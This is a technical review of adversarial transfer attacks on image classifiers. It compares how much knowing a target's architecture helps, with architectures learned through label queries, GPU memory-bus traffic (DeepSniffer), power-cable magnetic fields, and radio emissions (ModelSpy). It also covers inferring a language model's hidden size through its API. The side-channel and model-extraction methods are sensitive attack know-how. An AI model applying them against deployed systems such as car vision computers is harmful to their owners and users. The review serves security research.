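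With 100 images, a difference of 3.5 points could easily be noise. Its standard error is about 2.3 points if we treat the results as 500 independent trials, 100 for each target family. The true uncertainty could be smaller if both attacks tended to fail on the same images, or larger because all five target families were tested on the same images. The larger differences for ResNet and DenseNet targets are better evidence that related models make good surrogates, although each is also based on 100 images.

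### Why the gain is small

Much of the reason is that the baseline ensemble contained a network from every family, so it always included one from the target's family. The attacker with the metamodel gained only by dropping the other four families and adding more networks from the target's. Oh and colleagues do not say whether the ensemble's network from the target's family could be the target itself, which would make the baseline even stronger.

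Other baselines make the same knowledge look much more valuable:

| Baseline | Its misclassification rate | Share of the gap closed by knowing the true family |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong family | 61.0% | 65% |
| Best wrong family for each target | 79.6% | 32% |
| Ensemble of all five families | 82.2% | 22% |

SqueezeNet lowers the last figure. Without it, relatives averaged 92.0% and the ensemble 85.3%, so knowing the family would close about 46% of the gap. It would be unfair to exclude SqueezeNet just because it weakens the result, but an attacker who identified a SqueezeNet could train more than one surrogate or add SqueezeNets to the ensemble.

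Untargeted attacks also leave little room for improvement, since many surrogates can cause some kind of error. Goodfellow's 2018 overview, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reproduces an experiment from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* in which perturbations computed on an ensemble of four networks left a fifth with an accuracy between 0% and 6%. Even VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no close relative among the other four, classified only 6% and 5% of the images correctly. The perturbations were large, with a root mean square change of about 17 levels out of 255 in pixel values, but under those conditions knowing the family could add almost nothing. Targeted attacks leave more room for improvement, and the DeepSniffer experiments of 2019 found a much larger effect there.

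The family also describes a network only loosely. The five ResNets ranged from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, and the researchers always left out the target, so no surrogate in the family attack had exactly the target's layers. They therefore call their within-family results a lower bound. Networks from the target's family are not always the best surrogates. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the images perturbed on VGG-16, 18% of those perturbed on ResNet-152 and 21% of those perturbed on ResNet-101. These differences are tiny, but they don't suggest that a ResNet is the better choice.

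The 20% is best read as an early measurement of how much knowing the architecture family helps an untargeted attack, compared with a strong baseline. It does not establish how much knowing the exact architecture would help.

### Later attempts to learn from queries

Returning only the top label seems not to be enough to protect a service on larger tasks, though the digit experiments suggested it could be. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, identified which of 35 public ImageNet classifiers a label-only service was using, even when its owner had modified the classifier, for example by pruning it or compressing its inputs. They sent ordinary photographs on which the known classifiers disagreed and compared the labels. The method found the right original 81.3% of the time with 100 queries and 91.8% with 500, and could abstain when no candidate matched well. Labels probably reveal more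 on ImageNet because its classifiers make many more mistakes than digit classifiers, and the mistakes differ between classifiers. The attacker gets the approximate weights along with the architecture, but only if the target is a modified copy of a model they already have.

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, used the same kind of comparison to choose surrogates. Among 48 ImageNet models, attacks often transferred best between models with similar architectures, but not always. For example, EfficientNet-B0 was a better surrogate for a large MixNet than a medium MixNet was. The researchers then excluded every surrogate whose architecture was similar to the target's and tested whether they could identify good surrogates among the rest using 200 label-only queries.

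They scored each attack by how much it had to distort the image. A score of 1 means as little distortion as a white-box attack, and 0 means as much as an attack that sends the target 2,000 queries. With an attack that randomly transforms the image while computing gradients, the average scores were:

| How the attacker chose surrogates | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
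| By similarity to the target's answers | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| By transfer to the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| By both | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Choosing surrogates by their answers clearly beats choosing at random. But the attacker can do better without querying the target, by checking which surrogates produce examples that fool the attacker's other models. Adding queries to that check raised the score by only 0.02. Three random surrogates also beat one carefully chosen surrogate. Queries might help more if the attacker could use them to find surrogates from the target's own family, but this test excluded those surrogates.

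*DREAM* (2024) found that a metamodel also loses substantial accuracy when the attacker does not know what data the target was trained on, because two networks with the same layers but different training data can give different outputs for the same queries. It treats the problem as learning attributes that carry over to unfamiliar kinds of data, and suggests using the result to choose a surrogate's architecture.

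Researchers have also used query methods on large language models. Most of these are transformers, so the family is usually easy to guess, but the sizes are secret. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the hidden dimension d, the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A model scores all possible next tokens by multiplying a list of d numbers by a fixed matrix. The lists of scores from any number of prompts therefore vary in at most d independent directions, and counting these directions gives an estimate of d. Earlier attacks needed an option to adjust the scores, which providers have since restricted. The newer attack needs only the probability of each token the model produces, and it also uses response times to estimate the number of layers and weights.

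On 32 open models, the estimate of d was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least three billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. With an error that large, a 40-layer model could be estimated to have 19 or 61 layers, so the attacker could not build a surrogate with the same architecture from these estimates alone. The attack also needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights, which would cost more than $200,000 at one dollar per million tokens.

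## Reading the architecture from memory traffic: DeepSniffer, 2019

Oh and colleagues could use queries to tell which family an ImageNet classifier belonged to, but not how its layers were arranged. An attacker with access to the hardware can learn much more. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) reconstructed a ResNet-18 almost layer by layer from the memory traffic of the graphics processor (GPU) that ran it. A targeted attack succeeded 75.9% of the time with surrogates based on the reconstruction, compared with at most 25.5% with surrogates from other families. The 2019 paper was titled *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, and the final version appeared in 2020 as *DeepSniffer*.

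### What the memory bus reveals

The attacker needs physical access to one device, such as the driver-assistance computer from a car. Anything learned from it also helps in attacking other cars that run the same network. The attacker watches the bus between the GPU and its memory, and the PCIe bus, which carries the signals that start and end each task on the GPU. The attack needs only timings, addresses and amounts of data, so encrypting the data does not prevent it.

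The attacker first works out the order of the layers. A GPU runs each layer as one or more small programs called kernels. For each kernel, the attacker records how long it ran, how much it read and wrote, and how far back in the sequence its inputs came from. One kernel's measurements can be ambiguous. A classifier that looked at kernels one at a time got about 30% of them wrong, and more than half in deeper networks. Hu and colleagues therefore used a method from speech recognition, where the surrounding words help identify an unclear one. Neighboring layers help in the same way because, for example, a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution. They trained a recurrent network on traces from thousands of randomly generated architectures, then tested it on well-known ones. One would have to insert, delete or replace about 4% of the layers to correct its output for ResNet-34,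 7% for ResNet-152 and 14% for the large version of NASNet, which has a more complicated layout.

The next step is to find the connections between layers. While a network classifies an image, the GPU reads the weights and the image but doesn't write to them. It writes the intermediate results, called feature maps, and reads them back later. So if the ninth layer reads from an address that the sixth layer wrote to, the sixth feeds the ninth. This exposes skip connections, and part of the address trace is enough to find them.

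Sizes are the least certain part. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative values with zero, has to fetch nearly all of its input from memory because so little of it is still in the GPU's cache. The amount it reads is therefore close to the size of the feature map, and the neighbouring layers must fit that size. For a convolution with input width W, filter width K, padding P and stride S, the output width is

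⌊(W + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

Several settings can fit the same measurements. For example, with a stride of 1, a filter of width 3 with padding 1 and a filter of width 5 with padding 2 both produce an output as wide as the input. Hu and colleagues chose at random among the settings that fitted.

Their reconstruction of ResNet-18 got two layers wrong, omitting a batch normalisation layer in the first block and adding an extra ReLU in a late one. Neither kind of layer changes the size of a feature map, so these errors did not affect the size estimates. The four versions the researchers used as surrogates also had some wrong dimensions, so none matched the target's architecture exactly.

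Hu and colleagues used nvprof, Nvidia's profiling tool, to emulate the bus observations on a K40 GPU, and did not attach a probe to either bus. Real measurements would probably be noisier, but the method can tolerate some noise. Raising the random noise in the measurements from 5% to 30% doubled the error rate in the layer sequence from 8% to 16%. The researchers cite existing tools for recording memory addresses but did not test that step.

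### The attack on ResNet-18

The researchers picked ten ImageNet classes at random and took 100 images from each. They tried to make the ResNet-18 give a particular wrong label, in some cases close to the true class and in others far from it. They used the ensemble method that Liu and colleagues had introduced in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, with four surrogates at a time:

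| Surrogates | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixed: SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet, DenseNet | 14.6% |
| VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19 | 18.1% |
| DenseNet-121, 161, 169 and 201 | 25.5% |
| ResNet-34, 50, 101 and 152 | 43.0% |
| Four reconstructions of ResNet-18 | 75.9% |

The 2019 version describes the result as a "50.4% improvement", which is a difference in percentage points. The success rate almost tripled, from 25.5% with the DenseNets, the best surrogates outside the target's family, to 75.9%.

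An attacker who knows only that the target is some kind of ResNet can raise the attack's success rate from 25.5% to 43.0%, a gain of 17.5 points. Reconstructing the layers adds another 32.9 points, so about a third of the improvement comes from knowing the model family and two thirds from knowing the finer structure. If we treat the 1,000 images as independent, the standard error of each difference is about two points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain either gain.

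The 32.9 points do not measure the value of getting every detail right, though, because only ResNet-34 among the other four ResNets has the same type of block as ResNet-18, and the other three are much deeper. An attacker who learned only the block type and the approximate depth might get much of the benefit. Reconstructions with wrong dimensions also succeeded, which suggests the same. An ensemble of four separately trained ResNet-34s would have been a useful comparison.

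The reconstructions may also have succeeded because small ResNets are good surrogates for almost any target. Maia and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 was better at fooling a VGG-16 than another VGG-16 was. Using the reconstructions against a VGG or a DenseNet would test this explanation. If they did just as well there, their match with the target would not explain their success. Hu and colleagues do not report such a test.

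DeepSniffer also tests random ensembles on a single pair of classes, each made of four surrogates drawn from the public architectures. These succeeded 17% of the time on average and 34% at best, and every ensemble above 20% included a ResNet. This is some evidence that resemblance to the target matters, but it could also be that ResNets are good surrogates in general.

There is no white-box result for comparison, so the share of the gap closed depends on the assumed white-box success rate. If that rate were 100%, the reconstruction would close 68% (50.4 / 74.5) of the gap measured from the DenseNets, and knowing the family alone would close 23%. If it were 90%, the shares would be 78% and 27%. A rate of 100% is plausible, since the targeted examples of Liu and colleagues always fooled the network used to compute them.

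A more serious limitation is that the experiment had only one victim, and the surrogates were all trained for the same task, ImageNet classification. Memory traffic reveals the layers but not the training data or recipe, and Hwang and colleagues found that different training can cut transfer between two ResNet-50s by more than half. An attacker who steals a device with a custom classifier should therefore expect a smaller gain than Hu and colleagues found, unless the attacker can also get data similar to what the classifier was trained on.

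### Why targeted attacks need a closer surrogate

Oh and colleagues gained only 3.5 points in their untargeted attack, partly because their baseline was stronger. The attacker's goal probably matters a lot too.

Let z_k be the score that the target model gives to class k, and let y be the correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds if z_k > z_y for at least one wrong class k. A targeted attack towards class t needs z_t > z_k for every other class k, which means 999 conditions on ImageNet. A perturbation from a poor surrogate may still lower z_y enough for some other class to score highest, but it is much less likely to make one particular class score highest.

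Liu and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph of an anemone fish. They varied the image along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and recorded how five networks labelled each result. The networks stopped recognising the fish at almost the same places. Further out their labels differed, even among the three ResNets. No network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in this plane, so most targeted attacks confined to it would have been impossible.

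They then looked at a targeted example computed on four networks, leaving out ResNet-101. The region of images that ResNet-101 gave the chosen label had nearly the same centre as the other networks' regions but was much smaller. A perturbation can easily miss such a small region, and a surrogate that resembles the target more closely should give the attacker a better idea of where it lies. This explanation is plausible, though it is based on only one photograph.

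Targeted attacks computed on a single surrogate transferred their chosen label to another network at most 4% of the time, even between ResNets. With ensembles of four surrogates, the rate rose to 38% to 46% against ResNets outside the ensemble, which in each case included two other ResNets. The rates were 24% against VGG-16 and 11% against GoogLeNet, which had no closely related network in the ensemble. Untargeted attacks computed on ensembles had worked almost perfectly against all five networks.

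These results also suggest that knowing the target's architecture helps most when an attack is neither very weak nor very strong. A surrogate model with a similar architecture can't help much if targeted examples almost never transfer, and the attacker doesn't need one if they almost always do.

### Stronger targeted attacks

Recent experiments confirm that targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked a ConvNeXt and two transformers, ViT and Swin, with perturbations of up to 16/255 crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50. The average success rate of OPS was 71.9% for untargeted attacks and 11.7% for targeted ones. The rate fell from 49.4% to 1.6% for MEF, a method that looks for perturbations in flat regions of the loss, and from 6.2% to zero for PGD. In *The Scissors Effect* (2026),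 a targeted momentum attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 0.2% of the time against Swin and 0.6% against Inception-v3.

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, like the surrogate. The untargeted OPS attack fooled it about 1.3 times as often as it fooled the two transformers on average, and the targeted attack fooled it 2.7 times as often. We would expect this if targeted attacks depend more on how closely the attacked model resembles the surrogate, although the difference in percentage points was smaller for the targeted attack (13) than for the untargeted one (17).

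Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran these attacks for only ten steps, which may be too few. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes work from 2021 which found that researchers had underestimated targeted transfer by stopping too early. The loss function also matters. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the target class's score, z_t, is p_t − 1, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for that class. As p_t approaches 1, the gradient almost vanishes and further steps achieve little. Maximising z_t directly avoids this problem.

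The benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which had the same surrogate architecture and budget, allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones. Averaged over the seven other ordinary networks, three convolutional and four transformers, the success rates were:

| Method | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% |
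| STM | 79.3% | 15.1% |

All five methods transform the image while computing the gradient. Four of them lose most of their success when the attack is targeted. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step, loses only eight points. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), designed for targeted attacks, averaged 54.0% on the same networks.

Similarity to the surrogate did not reliably predict how easily a model was fooled. Visformer, a transformer, was easier to fool than VGG-16 under both L2T (93.6% against 80.5%) and BSR (55.8% against 27.2%), even though the surrogate, like VGG-16, was convolutional. The broad type of network may therefore be a poor predictor of targeted transfer, even if a close structural match helps a great deal.

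With L2T, a single surrogate of the wrong architecture did about as well on average as the four reconstructions did against ResNet-18. The figures are not directly comparable, because the targets differed and Hu and colleagues do not state a perturbation budget. But they suggest that a better attack algorithm can make up for much of what the attacker does not know about the architecture.

The benchmark did not include a separately trained ResNet-50 as a target, so its results don't measure how much a matching architecture would add to L2T. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, knowing the architecture could add at most 11 to 21 points against the three convolutional networks, far less than the 50 that Hu and colleagues gained. It could add up to 58.5 points against ViT, which L2T fooled only 41.5% of the time.

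## Reading the architecture from a power cable: Maia et al., 2021

Hu and colleagues attacked only one network, and none of their surrogates exactly matched its layers. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and colleagues attacked six targets, using both reconstructed and same-architecture surrogates for each. The reconstructed surrogates worked about as well as the same-architecture ones. But knowing the architecture helped far more against some targets than others, and against VGG-16, a ResNet surrogate worked better than one with VGG-16's own architecture.

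### From a magnetic field to a list of layers

The current a GPU draws varies with the operation it is running, and this current creates a magnetic field around the power cable. Maia and colleagues held a three-dollar sensor within millimetres of the cable and sampled the field 47,000 times a second while the target network processed one batch of inputs. The GPU finishes each step, such as a convolution or an activation function, before it starts the next, and the signal drops sharply in between. A recurrent network trained on recordings of 500 networks with known architectures labels each sample with the step that produced it, using the samples before and after it as context.

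Other small networks estimate the sizes of each layer. These estimates often don't fit together, so the attacker looks for whole numbers xᵢ that stay as close as possible to the estimates xᵢ*:

minimise Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

subject to rules such as that each layer's output must have the size that the next layer expects. DeepSniffer chose at random among the sizes that fitted, whereas this method picks the consistent set nearest to the measurements.

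On a Titan V, the labels were right for 96.8% of samples, and every step was correct in the reconstructions of 40 of 64 test networks. On average, correcting a reconstruction would mean editing about 12% of the network's steps. Most samples come from long convolutions, so the overall accuracy masks weaker results on rarer steps. For example, only 37% of the samples labelled as average pooling were actually average pooling.

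The sensor also cannot detect which step feeds which, so the attack cannot recover networks with complicated branching. To train the recognisers, the attacker needs a GPU similar to the target's. The batch must be large enough to keep the target's GPU busy, about 64 to 96 images for an ImageNet network, and according to the published abstract, the attacker knows the batch size. Other programs can obscure the signal if they use nearly half of the GPU. The tests covered convolutional, fully connected and recurrent networks, but not transformers.

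### Reconstructed and exact architectures compared

For the transfer test, Maia and colleagues took six CIFAR-10 classifiers and reconstructed each from recordings on four models of GPU. They trained the reconstructions on CIFAR-10, the targets' own dataset, and did the same with one surrogate for each exact architecture. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, about 8/255, in steps of 0.003. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 attempts in which the target gave a wrong label:

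| Target | Exact architecture | GTX-960 | GTX-1080 | Titan X | Titan V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.70 | 98.56 | 97.88 | 98.32 | 98.48 |
| ResNet-34 | 92.46 | 92.51 | 90.86 | 93.45 | 93.65 |
| ResNet-101 | 92.95 | 91.20 | 86.24 | 84.47 | 91.27 |
| VGG-11 | 60.24 | 63.41 | 64.69 | 61.89 | 64.39 |
| VGG-16 | 74.29 | 72.57 | 55.19 | 77.36 | 72.77 |
| AlexNet | 62.70 | 58.90 | 56.83 | 68.41 | 60.17 |

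None of these is a true white-box attack, since every surrogate has its own weights. The reconstructions averaged 78.9% and the exact architectures 80.1%. The reconstruction did better in 13 of the 24 cases, probably because of chance differences in training, since there is no obvious reason why errors in the layers would help.

A few reconstructions did much worse. On the GTX-1080, the reconstructed ResNet-18 matched the exact one, but the reconstructed ResNet-101 and VGG-16 fell short by 7 and 19 points, respectively. With 5,000 attempts, the standard error of each rate is at most 0.7 points, so the choice of images cannot explain these gaps.

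Random variation in training probably can't explain all of the 19-point drop either. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of several architectures on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, then attacked each copy with adversarial examples made on the others, using 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.1 points for ResNet-18 and 1.7 for VGG-11, or 4.3 for VGG-11 with a different optimiser. These averages can hide variation on individual images, and *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports noticeable differences between two surrogates with the same architecture and training data. Still, a drop of 19 points looks more like an error in the reconstruction.

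An attacker can't reliably detect a bad reconstruction by checking its accuracy on normal images. The poor VGG-16 had the lowest accuracy of the four, 89.3% against about 91% for the others. But the ResNet-101 that transferred worst, the one from the Titan X, classified 91.85% of normal images correctly, almost the best of its group.

### How much the exact architecture adds

Maia and colleagues also tried every exact-architecture surrogate on the other five targets. Each row of this table shows how often the different surrogates fooled one target, in percent:

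| Target | ResNet-18 surrogate | ResNet-34 surrogate | ResNet-101 surrogate | VGG-11 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate | AlexNet surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 10.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 90.7 | 92.5 | 87.0 | 57.8 | 61.5 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 57.5 | 54.2 | 10.2 |
| VGG-11 | 48.0 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 60.2 | 41.6 | 11.6 |
| VGG-16 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 83.0 | 65.5 | 74.3 | 10.4 |
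| AlexNet | 30.6 | 32.3 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 29.6 | 62.7 |

The gain from the right architecture depends heavily on the baseline:

| Target | Average wrong guess | Best wrong guess | Gain over the average | Gain over the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.9% | 97.2% (ResNet-34) | 29.8 points | 0.5 points |
| ResNet-34 | 61.3% | 90.7% (ResNet-18) | 31.1 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 56.9% | 82.3% (ResNet-34) | 36.1 | 10.7 |
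| VGG-11 | 41.3% | 54.0% (ResNet-101) | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| VGG-16 | 66.2% | 86.6% (ResNet-18) | 8.1 | −12.4 |
| AlexNet | 32.6% | 40.0% (VGG-11) | 30.1 | 22.8 |

The mean gain is about 26 points over the average wrong guess but only 5 over the best one. AlexNet accounts for much of the difference, because it is a terrible surrogate for everything except another AlexNet. Its perturbations may do almost nothing to the other targets. Those targets misclassify between 7% and 11% of normal images anyway, and the attacks from AlexNet succeeded 10% to 12% of the time. (The definition of success that Maia and colleagues give does not exclude images that the target already got wrong.)

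A fixed default is a more realistic baseline than either. An attacker who knew nothing about the six targets and used ResNet-34 against all of them would have succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 80.1% for one who knew each architecture. Without AlexNet, the rates are 81.8% and 83.5%, so knowing the exact architecture of the other five networks would have raised the average success rate by less than two percentage points over a good default.

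The result might look different with a larger and more varied set of architectures. Three of the six targets were ResNets, which favours a ResNet as the default. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, ran a similar comparison on ImageNet with five architectures, using a momentum attack and a budget of 0.05. With fully trained surrogates, the targets' accuracy under attack was:

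| Target | Same architecture | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.4% | 8.5% (SENet-18) |
| SENet-18 | 5.6% | 5.5% (ResNet-18) |
| MobileNetV2 | 4.6% | 15.6% (ResNet-18) |
| GoogLeNet | 18.1% | 24.1% (ResNet-18) |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.5% | 15.1% (ResNet-18) |

Lower accuracy means a better attack. Here the matching architecture gave the best attack in four cases and practically tied in one. Its mean advantage over the best alternative was 5.5 points, close to the 5 points on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 was the best alternative for every target except itself, so an attacker with some experience could have found it without knowing the target's architecture.

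### When another architecture is the better surrogate

Adversarial examples made on each of the three ResNets fooled VGG-16 more often than those made on another VGG-16, by 9 to 12 percentage points. One unlucky training run is unlikely to explain this, because the four reconstructions of VGG-16 amount to four more attempts at the same surrogate, and the best of them reached 77.4%, below the worst ResNet at 83.0%.

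One possible reason ResNet-18 did so well against VGG-16 is that its loss is smoother. Miller and Vosoughi found that ResNet-18 was the strongest of five surrogates on CIFAR-10, and suggest that this was because its loss curved the least. In their tests, gradient similarity and curvature both helped predict how well attacks transferred. Miller and Vosoughi did not test a VGG, so applying their explanation to VGG-16 is conjecture.

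Another possible explanation is skip connections, which ResNets have and VGGs lack. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) tested attacks from a ResNet-18 on a VGG-19, computing the gradient through only some of the ResNet's connections, and identified skip connections as a source of transferability. This is closer to the case here, but it still doesn't show that skip connections account for the 12 points.

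PGD may also work poorly on VGGs themselves. When Ravikumar and colleagues attacked VGG-11 with full access, PGD fooled it on about 7,000 test images, while a different attack without a fixed budget fooled it on almost 8,500. The two attacks did equally well on ResNet-18 and on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation. If PGD was similarly ineffective on the VGG-16 surrogate, the perturbations may have been weak however well the two models' gradients matched. A stronger attack algorithm might then make VGG-16 the best surrogate. Nobody seems to have tried this on the networks Maia and colleagues used.

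ResNets are not always better surrogates than VGGs. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that attacks from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred significantly better than those from any other model. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), a new attack using VGG-16 as its surrogate averaged 98.4%. The paper attributes this to VGG's simpler and more generic features, but it also doesn't test the explanation. Even on CIFAR-10, Ravikumar and colleagues found that attacks from VGGs to ResNets generally worked better than attacks in the other direction. In the table above, however, attacks from ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16 more often (86.6%) than attacks from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-18 (74.0%).

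The differences between these studies probably come from the training, the dataset and the attack algorithm. The surrogate's depth has no simple effect either. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which attacked commercial image-recognition services, found that VGG-16 was a better surrogate than both shallower and deeper VGGs, and concluded that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

A matching architecture is still a sensible first choice. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) compared AlexNet, ResNet and VGG and found that attacks succeeded most often when the surrogate and target shared an architecture. VGG was the easiest target for attacks built on the other two, which may partly explain why ResNets do so well against it. But an attacker who learns that the target is a VGG-16 should probably keep a ResNet in the ensemble and add a VGG-16.

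### A second check on handwritten digits

Maia and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST with four little-known networks that they had downloaded, two convolutional (CNN1 and CNN2) and two fully connected (DNN1 and DNN2). They made the reconstructions from a GTX-1080. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Surrogate | CNN1 | CNN2 | DNN1 | DNN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the target | 80.2 | 87.8 | 99.9 | 87.4 |
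| CNN1 | 85.8 | 22.6 | 78.5 | 47.6 |
| CNN2 | 39.5 | 88.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| DNN1 | 76.8 | 23.9 | 99.9 | 80.3 |
| DNN2 | 70.3 | 21.9 | 97.5 | 86.0 |

The matching architecture beat every wrong guess this time. Its margin over the best wrong guess was between 2 and 9 points for three targets and 64.5 points for CNN2. The reconstructions came within 6 points of the matching architecture and once did slightly better.

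Like AlexNet in the CIFAR-10 test, CNN2 is a poor surrogate for other networks, and they are poor surrogates for it. Knowing the architecture may therefore be most valuable when the target is unusual, because the attacker has no popular model to use as a surrogate. This would matter for companies that design their own networks, but two examples are not much evidence.

In this experiment, the basic type of network did not predict how well one network fooled another. CNN1 was as bad at fooling CNN2 as the fully connected networks were, and DNN1 fooled CNN1 almost twice as often as CNN2 did. Hwang and colleagues found that basic type mattered most across 69 ImageNet models, so the digit networks may be too small and too few to show the pattern.

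### Does the reconstruction give a white-box attack?

Maia and colleagues claim that their reconstruction amounts to a white-box attack, based on a comparison with surrogates that share the target's architecture. The gap between either method and an attack that uses the target's weights depends on the target.

Maia and colleagues did not run PGD on the targets themselves, but *DeepSteal* (2021) reports white-box results for three of the same architectures on CIFAR-10, with the same budget. PGD left ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with an accuracy of 0% and VGG-11 with 4.6%. Using those results as the ceiling gives a rough estimate of how much of the white-box gap the exact architecture closed:

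| Target | Exact architecture | White-box attack | Share closed, from the average wrong guess | Share closed, from the best wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.7% | 100% | 93% | 18% |
| ResNet-34 | 92.5% | 100% | 81% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 95.4% | 35% | 15% |

For ResNet-18, the attack was almost as good as a white-box attack, but so was an attack from ResNet-34. For VGG-11, the attack fell 35 points short of white-box, and the reconstructions averaged 63.6%, still 32 points short. The VGG-11 ceiling is the least certain, because PGD was less successful against the VGG-11s that Ravikumar and colleagues trained. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) also found that a separately trained surrogate did worse than a white-box attack, in tests on a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 5/255.

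Maia and colleagues suggest that architecture matters more than weights in deep networks, but less in shallow ones such as VGG-11 and AlexNet. Depth alone does not explain their results well. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weight layers, yet attacks between two copies of the same network succeeded 74% of the time for VGG-16 and 98% for ResNet-18. Ravikumar and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to VGG-11 raised transfer between copies from 59% to 83%, without adding any convolutional layers. With a different optimiser, the same change did not help (52% without, 49% with), so training matters too.

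Maia and colleagues also compare their results on ResNets, which range from 84% to 99%, with the 75.9% that Hu and colleagues achieved. This comparison does not show which reconstruction method is better, because Hu and colleagues ran a targeted attack on ImageNet, which is much harder than an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10.

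## Convolutional networks and transformers: ModelSpy, 2026

ModelSpy, built by Xiao and colleagues, reads a network's architecture from the GPU's radio emissions at a distance of up to 6 metres, whereas the power-cable study needed a sensor within millimetres of the target's power cable. Xiao and colleagues used the reconstructions to attack four convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a type of model the power-cable study did not attack. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction of the transformer beat the best surrogate with a different architecture by 39 percentage points. For ResNet-101, the reconstruction gave no advantage.

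### From radio waves to layers

A GPU's memory clock, voltage regulators and other components constantly emit radio waves. While the GPU runs a network, its memory traffic makes these waves stronger and weaker, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave to transmit sound:

received signal(t) = carrier(t) × memory activity(t)

Different layers use the memory differently, so changes in the signal's strength reveal the sequence of layers. The attacker records the signal at about 5 GHz with a radio receiver and antenna that fit in a backpack. The recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

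ModelSpy filters out noise and then works much like the power-cable attack. One neural network labels each moment of the signal with a type of layer, and smaller ones estimate settings such as the filter size or the number of attention heads. Training these networks requires labelled recordings, and labelling radio signals by hand is slow. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained the system first on memory traces from 2,300 architectures, which a profiler on the attacker's own computer can record and label automatically. They then needed radio recordings of only 260 more architectures.

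They tested ModelSpy on another 260 architectures and five Nvidia GPU models, normally with the antenna one metre away. It labelled 97.6% of the time steps with the right type of layer and got 94.0% of the settings right. As before, long layers inflate the 97.6%. On average, correcting the layer sequence would mean editing about 14% of it, and 20% for variants of ResNet-101.

In a separate test on one GPU model, accuracy at five metres was about 87% for layers and 82% for settings. At seven metres, layer accuracy fell to 42%. A concrete wall had little effect on accuracy.

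An unfamiliar GPU was a bigger problem. Averaging the published results for every pair of GPUs gives:

| GPU used to train ModelSpy | Accuracy for layers | Accuracy for settings |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the target's | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Different model, same generation | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| Different generation | 70.5% | 67.7% |

Training ModelSpy on data from several GPUs might help an attacker who does not know which one the target uses, as training on more than one software framework did. When Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy only on networks running in PyTorch, it labelled 67% of time steps correctly for a target running in TensorFlow. Adding TensorFlow to the training raised this to 95%.

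### The attack on five networks

The attack test used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, with 10,000 test images from each. Xiao and colleagues made the adversarial examples with FGSM, the one-step attack, and ε = 0.03, almost the same budget as in the power-cable study. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Surrogate | AlexNet target | VGG target | ResNet-34 target | ResNet-101 target | ViT target |
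|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47 | 26 | 25 | 29 | 20 |
| VGG | 17 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 36 | 68 | 56 | 13 |
| ResNet-101 | 7 | 40 | 60 | 58 | 12 |
| ViT | 7 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 59 |
| Reconstruction of the target | 44 | 49 | 64 | 56 | 59 |

The reconstructions came within four points of the exact architecture for every target. This was also true on CIFAR-100, where the reconstructions of AlexNet and VGG did slightly better than the originals.

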